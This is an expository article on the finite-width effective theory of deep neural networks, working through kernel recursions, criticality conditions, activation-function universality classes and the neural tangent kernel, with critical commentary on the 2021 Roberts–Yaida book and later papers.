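# The finite-width effective theory of deep networks and what it says about learned features

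## Random networks, preactivations and two meanings of "feature"

The finite-width effective theory of deep networks mathematically describes neural networks that have many, but not infinitely many, neurons in each layer. A neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons, with many adjustable parameters that are fitted to data by training. The theory starts from a network with randomly drawn parameters, works out the probability distribution of the signals in each layer, and then follows how training changes them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) sets out the theory at book length. It takes its methods from theoretical physics, in particular the renormalization group, a technique for describing a system at successively coarser scales.

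### The network and its random start

Roberts and Yaida work mostly with the multilayer perceptron, the plainest deep architecture, in which every neuron in a layer takes input from every neuron in the layer before. A neuron first multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The total is its preactivation, written z. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, and passes the result on. For neuron i in layer ℓ+1 and an input x,

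z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = b_i^(ℓ+1) + Σ_j W_ij^(ℓ+1) σ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)),

where b is the bias, W_ij is the weight on the signal from neuron j, and the sum runs over the neurons of layer ℓ. In the first layer the components of the input, such as the pixels of an image, stand in place of σ(z_j). The number of neurons in a hidden layer is the width n, the number of layers is the depth L, and the preactivations of layer L are the network's output. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 91 weights and biases.

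If every weight and bias started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, and the layer would behave as if it had only one neuron. Practitioners therefore draw the starting values at random. In the theory, each bias comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance C_b, and each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_W/n, where n is the width of the preceding layer. Dividing by n keeps the size of the preactivations from growing with n, since a sum of n independent terms has n times the variance of one. C_b and C_W are the initialization hyperparameters. The choice of them at which signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth is called criticality.

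Theorists study the whole ensemble of networks that such a draw could produce. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, gives the simplest reason: different draws give different functions, nothing favours one draw over another, and so the basic quantities must be averages over draws. Training supplies a second reason. Write θ for the starting parameters and θ* for the trained ones, and expand the trained network's output in a Taylor series. Schematically,

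f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) f′ + ½ (θ* − θ)² f″ + …

The function and all its derivatives on the right are evaluated at the random initialization, so any prediction about the trained network depends on their joint statistics there. Roberts and Yaida build their account of training on this expansion.

The alternative, reading the parameters directly, is not promising. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that take up about 700 gigabytes. Someone who had all of them would have no better way to predict an output than to run the model, and would find it even harder to explain why the model gave that output.

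### Mean, covariance and the connected four-point correlation

The mean E[z] of a random quantity z is its average over draws. The covariance of two random quantities, E[z₁z₂] − E[z₁]E[z₂], is positive when they tend to be large together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Preactivations at initialization have mean zero because each bias and weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The covariance of one neuron's preactivations on two inputs, such as two photographs, measures how similarly a typical random network treats them.

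A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has nothing to it beyond its covariances. Every higher average follows from them, and for a single variable the first such rule is E[z⁴] = 3E[z²]². The connected four-point correlation measures how far a distribution departs from this rule. For four variables it is

E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₂]E[z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₃]E[z₂z₄] − E[z₁z₄]E[z₂z₃],

and for a single variable it reduces to E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]². It vanishes for a Gaussian.

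Suppose a coin toss gives z = +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then E[z²] and E[z⁴] both equal 1, so the connected correlation is 1 − 3 = −2, far from the Gaussian value of 0. The sum of n independent tosses, divided by √n, still has variance 1, but its fourth moment is 3 − 2/n, so its connected correlation is −2/n, or −0.02 for a hundred tosses. By the central limit theorem, a scaled sum of many independent terms like this one approaches a Gaussian as n grows, and −2/n measures the remaining deviation at finite n.

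### Why wide networks are nearly Gaussian

A preactivation is the same kind of sum, over neurons instead of coins. In the first layer, for a fixed input, z is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width.

In the second layer the numbers that multiply the weights are themselves random. Hold the first layer fixed for a moment. A second-layer preactivation is then Gaussian with variance

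Ĝ = C_b + C_W · (1/n) Σ_j σ(z_j)²,

where the z_j are the first layer's preactivations. This variance differs from one draw to the next, because it contains an average over a finite number of random neurons. Letting the first layer vary again therefore gives a mixture of narrower and wider bell curves, and such a mixture has fatter tails than a single bell curve. The connected four-point correlation of one second-layer neuron equals three times the variance of Ĝ, which falls off as 1/n. For a ReLU network with C_b = 0 and C_W = 2 the integrals are easy to do by hand, and the correlation comes to 15/n times the square of the neuron's variance: 0.15 at a width of 100 and 0.015 at a width of 1,000.

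The random variance also makes the neurons in a layer statistically dependent. Two second-layer neurons have zero covariance, but they share the same Ĝ, so when one is unusually large in magnitude, the other is more likely to be large too. Roberts and Yaida describe this as an interaction between neurons. Its strength is the covariance of the two squared preactivations, which equals V/n. Here V is the four-point vertex, the theory's leading measure of non-Gaussianity.

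As the width goes to infinity, Ĝ stops fluctuating. The neurons of the second layer become independent, so the third layer's preactivations are again sums of many independent terms, and the argument repeats for every later layer. Each layer's preactivations are then Gaussian and completely described by one function, the kernel K, which gives the covariance of a neuron's preactivations on any two inputs. Radford Neal derived this limit for networks with a single hidden layer in 1996. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, and separately Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended it to deep networks. Halverson presents Neal's result as a central limit theorem for whole functions. He notes that the limit also exists for convolutional networks, common in image processing, as the number of channels goes to infinity, and for the attention networks behind language models, as the number of attention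 heads does.

The infinite-width limit greatly simplifies the description of a network. Roberts counts the numbers, or couplings, needed to specify the joint distribution of a network's output on a dataset. For an unrestricted distribution, the count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A Gaussian needs one covariance for each pair of inputs, counting each input paired with itself, so ten inputs require 55. The first correction in 1/n adds couplings among four inputs at a time, and their number grows as the fourth power of the number of inputs.

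With weights scaled in this way, an infinitely wide network keeps its random initial hidden representations during training and learns only how to combine them. The hidden layers of real networks do change, so Roberts and Yaida treat infinite width as a starting point and calculate the first correction for finite width.

### Effective theories and a renormalization step

An effective theory describes a system of very many parts through the few quantities that matter at the scale of interest. The ideal gas law, for example, gives a gas's approximate pressure from its temperature and density alone. It ignores the forces between molecules, so it is less accurate for dense gases, and physicists correct it by adding terms in rising powers of the density. Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), the post that announced the book, compares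 the infinite-width network to an ideal gas and the finite-width network to a real one. The inverse width, 1/n, corresponds to the density.

Renormalization is a way of reaching an effective theory one step at a time. Take a long row of small magnets, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1), and let each neighbouring pair contribute a factor e^(J·s·s′) to the probability of an arrangement. The number J is the coupling, and a larger J makes agreement between neighbours more likely. Now sum over both positions of every second magnet, so that only the other half remain in the description. This is coarse-graining. The remaining magnets obey a law of exactly the same form with a new coupling J′, where

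tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

Starting from J = 1, repeated steps take tanh J from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01, so on a coarse enough scale the magnets are practically independent. J = 0 is a fixed point, meaning that the step leaves it unchanged. Near it the coupling shrinks, so physicists call the coupling irrelevant there. The other fixed point is infinite J, where all the magnets agree. If tanh J starts at 0.99, its distance from 1 roughly doubles with each step at first, and a departure that grows like this is called relevant.

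Depth in the network plays the role that scale plays in the physicists' renormalization group flow. Roberts and Yaida take the joint distribution of the preactivations in two neighbouring layers and integrate over the earlier layer to get the distribution of the later one. K and V are among the quantities that change from layer to layer. They call this process "representation group flow".

The parallel is looser than the name suggests, because the magnets that survive a step are a subset of the original ones, while the neurons of the next layer are new variables with freshly drawn weights. In both cases, though, one can ask whether a small coupling grows or shrinks under repeated steps. Roberts and Yaida find that the finite-width interaction grows with depth, and that at criticality it grows in proportion to the number of layers. The expansion's small parameter in a deep network is therefore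 the depth-to-width ratio L/n, so a width that is ample for three layers may be inadequate for three hundred.

### The 2021 book and its aims

When the manuscript appeared in June 2021, Daniel Roberts was at MIT and Salesforce, and Sho Yaida was at Facebook AI Research. The cover lists Boris Hanin, of Princeton, as a research collaborator. Cambridge University Press published the print edition in 2022.

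Roberts and Yaida's central aim in the book is to derive the probability distribution of the function that a trained network computes, given a training set and a learning algorithm, from the network equation and the random initialization. This is hard because the Taylor series above has infinitely many terms, the terms are random functions that depend on one another, and the trained parameters depend on every detail of the training process. All three difficulties disappear at infinite width. At first order in 1/n they become manageable, because four terms of the series suffice, their joint distribution is nearly Gaussian, and perturbation theory handles the training. The expansion holds only while L/n is small. According to Roberts and Yaida, networks with large L/n behave chaotically and differ so much from draw to draw that no effective description exists.

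The book is limited as evidence in two ways. It deals mainly with multilayer perceptrons, with pointers for extending the method to other architectures, and it prints no experimental checks. Roberts and Yaida write in the preface that they verified their formulas numerically, that the plots stay in their own notebooks, and that readers can easily repeat the checks. That may well be true, but it leaves the published testing to other people. Meta AI's announcement went well beyond the book's derivations, promising that designers would be able to pick the best hyperparameters without any training and choose the best algorithm and architecture. Derivations alone cannot establish these claims about practice.

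### Two meanings of "feature"

Roberts and Yaida also connect their calculation to the usual account of how deep networks process images. In that account, the early layers detect edges, the middle layers combine edges into textures such as fur, and the later layers combine textures into ears and tails, from which the last layer estimates the probability that the image shows a cat. They write that their layer-to-layer flow makes this account concrete. Whether it does depends on which of two meanings of "feature" one uses.

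In the theory, a feature is a function of the input that the model combines with others to make its prediction. Roberts and Yaida first apply the word to any neuron, viewed as a function of the input. By this definition, a first-layer neuron in an untrained network is a feature, even if it adds up the pixels of a photograph with random weights and its value corresponds to nothing anyone would name. Later in their book, they switch to a definition from an older branch of machine learning, in which features are fixed functions of the input that a simple model adds up with adjustable weights. For a neural network, they take these to be the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. These derivatives make up the neural tangent kernel, which governs how a training step changes the output. Both definitions apply to random networks as well as trained ones.

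In interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal signals of trained models mean, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Suppose some weighted combination of one layer's activations in a trained image classifier is large when a photograph shows whiskers and close to zero when it does not. The combination defines a direction in the layer's activation space, and an interpretability researcher would say that the model has a whisker feature. This empirical claim may be false, because the combination might be just as large for any set of fine parallel lines, such as a comb or a wire fence. Researchers have to test it on such pictures.

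Roberts's essay conflates the two meanings. It uses fur and whiskers to illustrate the learning that infinite-width networks lack, and a few pages later it concludes from the L/n calculation that depth leads to representation learning. The calculation supports a claim about features in the first sense, namely that the functions a finite network combines change during training by an amount of order L/n. It does not show whether any of these functions comes to track whiskers.

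The question is whether we can learn anything about the features a trained model uses from the statistics that the effective theory computes. Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Derivations establish what follows from random weights and a small L/n, and simulations of random networks test whether those results hold at the widths people build. Training experiments test the harder part of the theory, in which the network's parameters are no longer random. Symmetry arguments bear on what such statistics could reveal even in principle, since the random draw treats all neurons in a layer alike. Only measurements of features in trained models directly address the second meaning of "feature".

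## Infinite width: the kernel recursion, criticality and classes of activation functions

At infinite width, the kernel K completely describes each layer of a random network, so we only need to know how K changes from one layer to the next. The rule for this change determines which values of C_b and C_W let a signal pass through many layers, and these values depend on the activation function.

### The kernel recursion

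Take two inputs, x and x′, and one neuron in layer ℓ+1. Multiply its preactivations on the two inputs and average over the random weights and biases of layer ℓ+1. The square of the bias contributes C_b. Any term that pairs the bias with a weight, or pairs two different weights, averages to zero, because the factors are independent and have mean zero. This leaves n terms in which a weight meets itself, and each of these contributes C_W/n:

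E[z_i(x) z_i(x′)] = C_b + C_W · (1/n) Σ_j E[σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′))].

All the neurons in layer ℓ have the same distribution, so the average over j equals the expectation for any one of them. Up to this point the calculation is exact at any width. Infinite width enters only in the last step. There the pair z_j(x), z_j(x′) is Gaussian with covariances given by layer ℓ's kernel, so the expectation becomes a Gaussian integral, written with angle brackets:

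K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z) σ(z′)⟩_K^(ℓ).

The kernel recursion starts from the first layer, where K^(1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W (x·x′)/n₀ and n₀ is the number of input components. For two inputs, it tracks the variance for each input and the covariance between them. The inputs enter only through their lengths and their inner product, so scrambling the pixels of two photographs in the same way leaves every kernel of an infinitely wide multilayer perceptron unchanged.

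### Two susceptibilities

For a single input the recursion involves only one number per layer. Write g(K) for ⟨σ(z)²⟩, the mean squared activation of a neuron whose preactivation has variance K. Then

K^(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W g(K^(ℓ)).

If K starts slightly away from a fixed point K* of this step, each layer multiplies the deviation by

χ∥ = C_W g′(K*),

which Roberts and Yaida call the parallel susceptibility. The name refers to a change of the input along its own direction, such as brightening a photograph, which changes its length and nothing else. Since the same factor applies in every layer, small departures from 1 matter a great deal. After 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of the original deviation, and a factor of 1.1 magnifies it about 117 times.

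A network must also keep different inputs apart. Let D be the mean squared difference between a neuron's preactivations on two inputs, which equals K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). The bias is the same for both inputs and cancels, so the next layer has

D^(ℓ+1) = C_W ⟨(σ(z) − σ(z′))²⟩.

If the inputs are close together, σ(z) − σ(z′) is approximately σ′(m)(z − z′), where m is the midpoint of z and z′. If they also have the same length, m and z − z′ have zero covariance, and since both are Gaussian they are independent. The average then splits into two factors, ⟨σ′(m)²⟩ and D. Each layer therefore multiplies D by

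χ⊥ = C_W ⟨σ′(z)²⟩,

the perpendicular susceptibility.

Roberts and Yaida define criticality by the conditions χ∥ = 1 and χ⊥ = 1 at the fixed point. Together with the fixed-point equation, these give three equations for the three unknowns K*, C_b and C_W, so an activation function usually has a few isolated critical points or none. For a trial value of K*, setting C_W = 1/⟨σ′²⟩ makes χ⊥ equal to 1, and setting C_b = K* − C_W⟨σ²⟩ makes K* a fixed point. One can then vary K* until χ∥ is also 1. The solution is valid only if C_b is not negative, because C_b is a variance.

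### The ordered and chaotic phases

The perpendicular condition is the older of the two. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found a transition from order to chaos in random recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. Ben Poole and colleagues described the corresponding phases of deep feedforward networks in 2016. In the ordered phase, where χ⊥ is below 1, the difference between two inputs shrinks with every layer, until the network gives practically the same output for a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. In the chaotic phase, where χ⊥ is above 1, the representations of two nearly identical photographs move apart until the distance between them no longer depends on how similar the photographs were. The boundary between the phases is called the edge of chaos.

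In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many layers a signal can pass through before it is lost. The squared distance changes by a factor of e about every 1/|ln χ⊥| layers, which is about 20 layers at χ⊥ = 0.95 and grows without limit as χ⊥ approaches 1. They proposed that this number limits how deep a network can be and still learn, which only training experiments can test. Roberts and Yaida credit this line of work with the first version of their analysis and regard the two methods as equivalent at infinite width.

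For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the edge of chaos is a line in the plane of C_W and C_b. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives this line in closed form, using the same expressions for C_W and C_b as above, with K* as the coordinate along it. The line starts at C_W = 1, C_b = 0, where K* = 0. This is the only point on the line where χ∥ is also 1.

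Elsewhere on the line, the network preserves small differences in direction but loses information about length. At K* = 0.05, for instance, C_W is about 1.09 and χ∥ about 0.91, so a signal of any other size closes half the gap to K* in about seven layers. Whether this loss matters depends on the data, and it may be harmless for images whose brightness is irrelevant.

Larger and more lasting differences shrink too, even on the line. Let ε be 1 minus the correlation between a neuron's preactivations on the two inputs. Caesar shows that for smooth activation functions on the edge of chaos it falls as

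ε_ℓ = ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ ℓ),

where κ measures the curvature of the activation function at the signal's typical size. With κ = 0.02, two pairs of inputs that start at ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 arrive at about 0.045 and 0.033 after 1,000 layers. The initial fivefold difference has almost gone. Near the end point κ goes to zero, but there the network is close to linear, and a linear network computes nothing that a single layer could not. The choice of a position on the line is therefore a compromise between nonlinearity and faithful transmission. At finite width the line itself moves, for tanh by about 8/n in C_W when C_b is 0.05.

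### ReLU, where every signal size is a fixed point

For ReLU the integrals need no computer. Half of a Gaussian's preactivations are negative and contribute nothing, and the other half pass through unchanged, so ⟨σ²⟩ = K/2. The slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so ⟨σ′²⟩ = 1/2. Both susceptibilities therefore equal C_W/2, whatever the value of K. With C_b = 0 the recursion is simply

K^(ℓ+1) = (C_W/2) K^(ℓ).

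The critical point is C_W = 2, C_b = 0, which practitioners already knew as Kaiming initialization. A 5% error in C_W compounds with depth. At C_W = 1.9, the variance is multiplied by 0.95 at each layer, and about 8% of it remains after 50 layers. At C_W = 2.1, it is multiplied by 1.05 at each layer and grows to about 11 times its starting value over the same depth. A 50-layer network might tolerate either error, but after 200 layers the variance would be about 0.004% of the original in the first case and about 17,000 times the original in the second.

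For ReLU with C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, the variance K keeps its input value through every layer. A dim photograph and a bright one therefore keep their different sizes at any depth, and ReLU has a continuous line of fixed points instead of a single K*. This follows from scale invariance, meaning that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Every function made of two straight lines that meet at the origin has the same property. If the slopes are a₊ on the right and a₋ on the left, the critical value is C_W = 2/(a₊² + a₋²), which gives 1 for a linear network and 2 for ReLU. With C_W at this value and a positive C_b, K grows by C_b per layer. Roberts and Yaida call this semi-criticality because the growth is linear, not exponential.

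Even critical ReLU networks make different inputs look more alike. The argument for χ⊥ assumed that the inputs were so close together that σ has the same slope for both. At a larger angle, some neurons are on for one input and off for the other. For C_b = 0 the integral is known exactly. If c is the correlation of the preactivations in one layer, the correlation in the next is

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π.

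Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0 in the first layer, 0.32 in the second, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. Convergence then slows, and Roberts and Yaida find that D eventually falls as 1/ℓ². This is much slower than exponential decay, but a very deep ReLU network still represents most images almost identically. Only the linear network preserves the kernel completely.

### Tanh, where the signal fades slowly

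Near zero, tanh z is approximately z − z³/3. Squaring it and taking the Gaussian average gives g(K) = K − 2K² + (17/3)K³ − …, and at the critical point C_W = 1, C_b = 0 the recursion becomes

K^(ℓ+1) = K^(ℓ) − 2(K^(ℓ))² + …

It is easier to follow 1/K, which rises by about 2 per layer once K is small. After many layers 1/K is therefore about 2ℓ, and

K^(ℓ) ≈ 1/(2ℓ),

whatever the size of the input. The variance is about 0.01 at layer 50 and 0.005 at layer 100. If C_W were 0.9 instead, each layer would multiply K by at most 0.9, and the signal would vanish exponentially.

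When two images differ slightly in direction, their squared difference D falls as 1/ℓ, at the same rate as K, so the angle between them does not shrink to zero. A difference in length falls faster, as 1/ℓ², and becomes negligible next to the rest of the kernel. But the later layers of a deep critical tanh network are almost linear, because preactivations with a variance of 0.01 are typically about 0.1 in size, and tanh(0.1) differs from 0.1 by only 0.3%.

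The same calculation works for any smooth function that passes through zero with a nonzero slope. Write σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ for its first three derivatives at zero. At C_b = 0 and C_W = 1/σ₁² the recursion is K → K + a₁K² + a₂K³ + …, with

a₁ = σ₃/σ₁ + (3/4)(σ₂/σ₁)².

If a₁ is negative, K falls as 1/(|a₁|ℓ). Tanh has a₁ = −2 and sine has a₁ = −1, so their kernels fall as 1/(2ℓ) and 1/ℓ. If a₁ is positive, the K² term pushes the signal away from zero, first slowly and then exponentially.

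### Half-stable functions, and functions with no critical point

The sign is positive for SWISH and GELU, two popular smooth relatives of ReLU. SWISH is z/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU is z times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is smaller than z. Both have a critical point at K* = 0 with C_W = 4 and C_b = 0, but a₁ is 0.75 for SWISH and about 1.9 for GELU, so the kernel does not stay at K* = 0. Roberts and Yaida find a second critical point for each, at a nonzero K*, listed below.

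| Class | Function | Critical C_b | Critical C_W | Kernel at criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | linear | 0 | 1 | stays at its starting value |
| Scale-invariant | ReLU | 0 | 2 | stays at its starting value |
| K* = 0 | tanh | 0 | 1 | falls as 1/(2ℓ) |
| K* = 0 | sine | 0 | 1 | falls as 1/ℓ |
| Half-stable | SWISH | 0.555 | 1.988 | approaches 14.32 from below only |
| Half-stable | GELU | 0.173 | 1.983 | approaches 3.56 from above only |
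| No critical point | sigmoid, softplus | none | none | exponential for every choice |

A half-stable fixed point K* attracts signals on one side and repels them on the other. Under the critical SWISH settings, a kernel that starts above 14.32 moves away to an ordinary fixed point near 14.5. Under the critical GELU settings, a kernel that starts below 3.56 ends near 3.2. However, the coefficient that drives the drift near K* is only about 3 in a million for SWISH and about 1 in 7,000 for GELU, so at practical depths a kernel near K* barely moves, and both functions behave much like ReLU. Their critical values of C_W are also within 1% of ReLU's.

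Some functions have no usable critical point. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), equals 1/2 at zero and has slope 1/4 there, so the two conditions can hold only with C_b = −4, which is impossible for a variance. Powers such as z² and z³ fail for any K*, because the ratio χ⊥/χ∥ for z^p is always p/(2p − 1), which equals 1 only for p = 1. The ratio also never reaches 1 for softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth approximation of ReLU. Subtracting a constant so that the function passes through zero gives the sigmoid a usable critical point, because it becomes a scaled tanh. The same shift does not work for softplus, because the shifted function has a₁ = 3/16 and its kernel grows exponentially.

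Roberts and Yaida conclude that SWISH and GELU are inferior to ReLU and that anyone who wants a smooth activation function should use tanh. This follows from the derivation for plain multilayer perceptrons initialized in this way, but it is doubtful as a general ranking because large language models commonly use GELU or close relatives of SWISH. Those models are not plain perceptrons, however, and the difference matters for criticality.

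### What residual connections change

A residual connection adds a layer's input directly to its output. In the simplest version, the preactivations of the next layer are γz^(ℓ) plus the usual bias and weighted sum, where γ is a fixed number that is often 1. The new weights are independent of z^(ℓ) and have mean zero, so the cross terms average out and the derivation goes through as before:

K^(ℓ+1) = γ²K^(ℓ) + C_b + C_W g(K^(ℓ)).

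Both susceptibilities also gain a γ² term. With γ = 1, each is 1 plus a term proportional to C_W, so a small weight variance no longer makes signals vanish, but signals can now grow too large. For ReLU with C_b = 0, the signal variance is multiplied by 1 + C_W/2 in each layer. At the standard value C_W = 2, it doubles in every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers.

One simple remedy is to use a smaller weight variance in deeper networks. If C_W = c/L, the total growth over L layers is about e^(c/2), however deep the network is. Another is to choose γ below 1 and set C_W = 2(1 − γ²), which makes the growth factor per layer exactly 1. Either way, each layer changes the signal only slightly, and a moderate error in C_W does less damage than in a plain network. With tanh and γ = 1, the growth is mild even without a remedy, because the squared activation never exceeds 1 and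 K therefore rises by at most C_W + C_b per layer.

In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022), Boris Hanin argues that without residual connections, batch normalization (a step that rescales signals during training) or similar devices, gradient-based training of deep fully connected networks succeeds only at criticality. Classes of activation functions derived from plain perceptrons therefore do not automatically apply to the architectures that practitioners use most.

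### What "universal" means

Physicists put materials in the same universality class when they behave the same way near a critical point, even though their microscopic details differ. In networks, the microscopic details correspond to the activation function, and the long-distance behaviour corresponds to the kernel's behaviour after many layers. Tanh and sine share a class because both kernels fall to zero as 1/ℓ. The power of ℓ is the same throughout the class, but the factor in front depends on the activation function. Deeper in the network, the kernel depends on fewer of the activation function's derivatives at zero, and the leading term depends only on a₁.

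The table simplifies the classification. Activation functions in the K* = 0 class that are not odd, meaning that σ(−z) differs from −σ(z), can have differences D that shrink at another rate, because the power is b₁/a₁ with b₁ = σ₃/σ₁ + (σ₂/σ₁)². Roberts and Yaida also note that one can balance σ₂ against σ₃ so that a₁ vanishes. If a₂ is then negative, K falls as 1/√ℓ, which makes a new class, and further tuning can produce a whole family of classes. Hanin writes that even the correct definition of universality for random networks is "still not fully understood".

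Universality has a different meaning in the study of systems with an absorbing state, which they can enter but never leave. Two inputs with identical preactivations in one layer have identical preactivations in every later layer, so a difference of zero between them is an absorbing state. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to untrained networks near the edge of chaos. These networks share the form of the curves that describe how signals propagate, and the details of a particular network only set constants that rescale the axes.

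### Crossing between classes by mixing activation functions

In the 2021 classification each function belongs to one class. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, found a way to move between classes continuously. They assign SWISH to each neuron with probability p and tanh with probability 1 − p, and keep the assignment fixed. In an infinitely wide layer the average over neurons is then a weighted average of the two functions' g:

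g(K) = p g_SWISH(K) + (1 − p) g_tanh(K).

Blending the two functions inside every neuron would not give this simple result, because squaring the blend produces a cross term. Near zero, g_SWISH is K/4 + (3/16)K² and g_tanh is K − 2K². The K² terms have opposite signs and cancel when the SWISH share p is 32/35, or about 0.91. The signal decays below this share, as it does for tanh, and grows above it.

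Lesser and Chowdhury tested this on random networks of width 500 and depth 20. The variance stayed level at p ≈ 0.83, not at 32/35 ≈ 0.91. They attribute the gap to the size of the inputs, since 32/35 holds only for very small signals. Reducing the input variance from 1 to 0.05 moved the transition to about 0.89, which supports this explanation. Their first-order correction gives about 0.90 at the smaller variance, but 0.60 at an input variance of 1, far below the observed 0.83. They acknowledge that at an input variance of 1 the formula predicts only the direction of the shift.

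They describe the network at the transition as having "statistical scale invariance", like ReLU but with smooth neurons. The comparison is only approximate, because ReLU's recursion is linear at every K, whereas the mixture's recursion lacks only the K² term. Their coefficients give a K³ term of +(12/11)K³ at p = 32/35, so a small signal still grows, by roughly 0.2% per layer at K = 0.05. For large signals, tanh neurons saturate and SWISH neurons act like ReLU, and the variance rises by a factor of about 1.45 per layer. In Roberts and Yaida's terms, the mixture is a finely tuned case with a₁ = 0 and a positive a₂, which makes its fixed point at zero unstable. The mixture can still be useful within a limited range of signal sizes and depths when smooth neurons are needed, for example to solve differential equations with a network.

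The paper also describes the nonzero fixed points of SWISH and GELU as stable, but Roberts and Yaida calculate that they are half-stable. The difference does not affect the transition, which depends on the behaviour near K = 0, but it does matter for what happens on the SWISH side. The nonzero fixed point of SWISH occurs at C_W ≈ 1.99 and C_b ≈ 0.56, whereas pure SWISH in the mixture experiment has C_W = 4 and C_b = 0, and with those settings the kernel grows without limit.

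A mixture that contains ReLU has no transition, because ReLU's K² term is exactly zero. Even a small share of tanh neurons makes the variance fall as 1/ℓ. An activation function that departs slightly from scale invariance will therefore leave the ReLU class at sufficient depth. Lesser and Chowdhury trained small image classifiers and found the best test results at intermediate values of p. Those networks had only two hidden layers, however, too few for a theory of very deep networks to explain much.

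### Classes of fluctuation instead of classes of kernel

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, uses "universality class" in yet another sense. The paper adds a random term to the recursion for K to represent the finite-width fluctuation of a layer's average σ². Near K = 0, the term's variance in each layer is 2D₁K + 2D₂K², where D₁ and D₂ are both proportional to 1/n. The signal then fluctuates from layer to layer. An avalanche is an uninterrupted run of layers in which the signal stays above a small threshold. Its duration is the number of layers in the run, and its size is the sum of K over those layers.

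At criticality, avalanches have no typical size. The frequencies of their sizes and durations follow power laws, and the exponents define the class. If D₁ dominates, Ghavasieh predicts that the frequency of avalanches falls as size^(−3/2) and duration^(−2), as in directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads and can die out. If D₁ is zero, he predicts size^(−4/3) and duration^(−3/2), as for a random walk. He ran the random recursion for 200 million steps at n = 1,000, and the measured exponents agreed in both cases. The random-walk values also match the exponents of 1.33 and 1.53 found in earlier simulations of tanh networks, which had been reported without an explanation.

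The tanh result is the firmer of the two. D₁ is proportional to the square of σ(0)σ′(0), so a nonzero D₁ requires σ(0) ≠ 0, which rules out a critical point at K* = 0 in Roberts and Yaida's analysis. Ghavasieh's example of the directed-percolation class is a set of Taylor coefficients for σ² that begins 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻³x + x². This polynomial is negative just below x = 0, but the square of a real function cannot be negative. The simulation confirms the mathematics of the random recursion, but it does not show that any activation function belongs to the directed-percolation class.

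For tanh at criticality, the random term has a variance of about 2K²/n per layer, so each layer typically changes K by a fraction of about √(2/n), or 4.5% at a width of 1,000. The same fluctuation contributes to the four-point vertex in Roberts and Yaida's theory.

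## Training near the kernel limit: how representations change at order depth over width

Almost all the results so far concern randomly initialized networks before training. The next question is how much training changes the hidden layers when L/n is small. To answer this, Roberts and Yaida apply their layer-by-layer method to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 for infinitely wide networks.

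### One gradient step

Write f(x) for the network's output and y for the correct label. Take as the loss half the squared difference between outputs and labels, summed over the training examples x_a. Gradient descent moves every parameter θ_μ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The distance is the derivative of the loss times ηλ_μ, where η is a global learning rate and λ_μ sets the relative speed of that parameter. To first order in η, the output on any input x then changes by

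Δf(x) = −η Σ_a H(x, x_a) (f(x_a) − y_a),

H(x, x′) = Σ_μ λ_μ (∂f(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ).

The NTK, H, is large for two inputs when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction, so it determines how a correction on one example spreads to others. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, critical weights and no biases, a training step on one photograph that raises its output by 1 also raises the output by 0.47 on a photograph whose input vector has the same length and lies at an angle of 60 degrees, and by 0.16 on one at right angles. H(x, x) is a sum of squares, so a small enough step always lowers the training loss, though it may not lower the loss on new examples.

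Roberts and Yaida use a relative learning rate of λ_b for a bias and λ_W/n for a weight, where n is the width of the preceding layer. If weights and biases had the same rate, H would grow in proportion to n. η would then have to shrink by a factor of n to keep training stable, and the biases would hardly train.

### The NTK recursion and the gradient problem

At infinite width the NTK takes the same value in every random draw. Write Θ for this value. It obeys a recursion much like the one for K:

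Θ^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = λ_b + λ_W ⟨σ(z)σ(z′)⟩ + C_W ⟨σ′(z)σ′(z′)⟩ Θ^(ℓ)(x, x′),

where the angle brackets are Gaussian averages with layer ℓ's kernel K. The first two terms come from the biases and weights of layer ℓ+1. The last term carries forward the contribution of all the earlier layers. The recursion starts from Θ^(1) = λ_b + λ_W (x·x′)/n₀.

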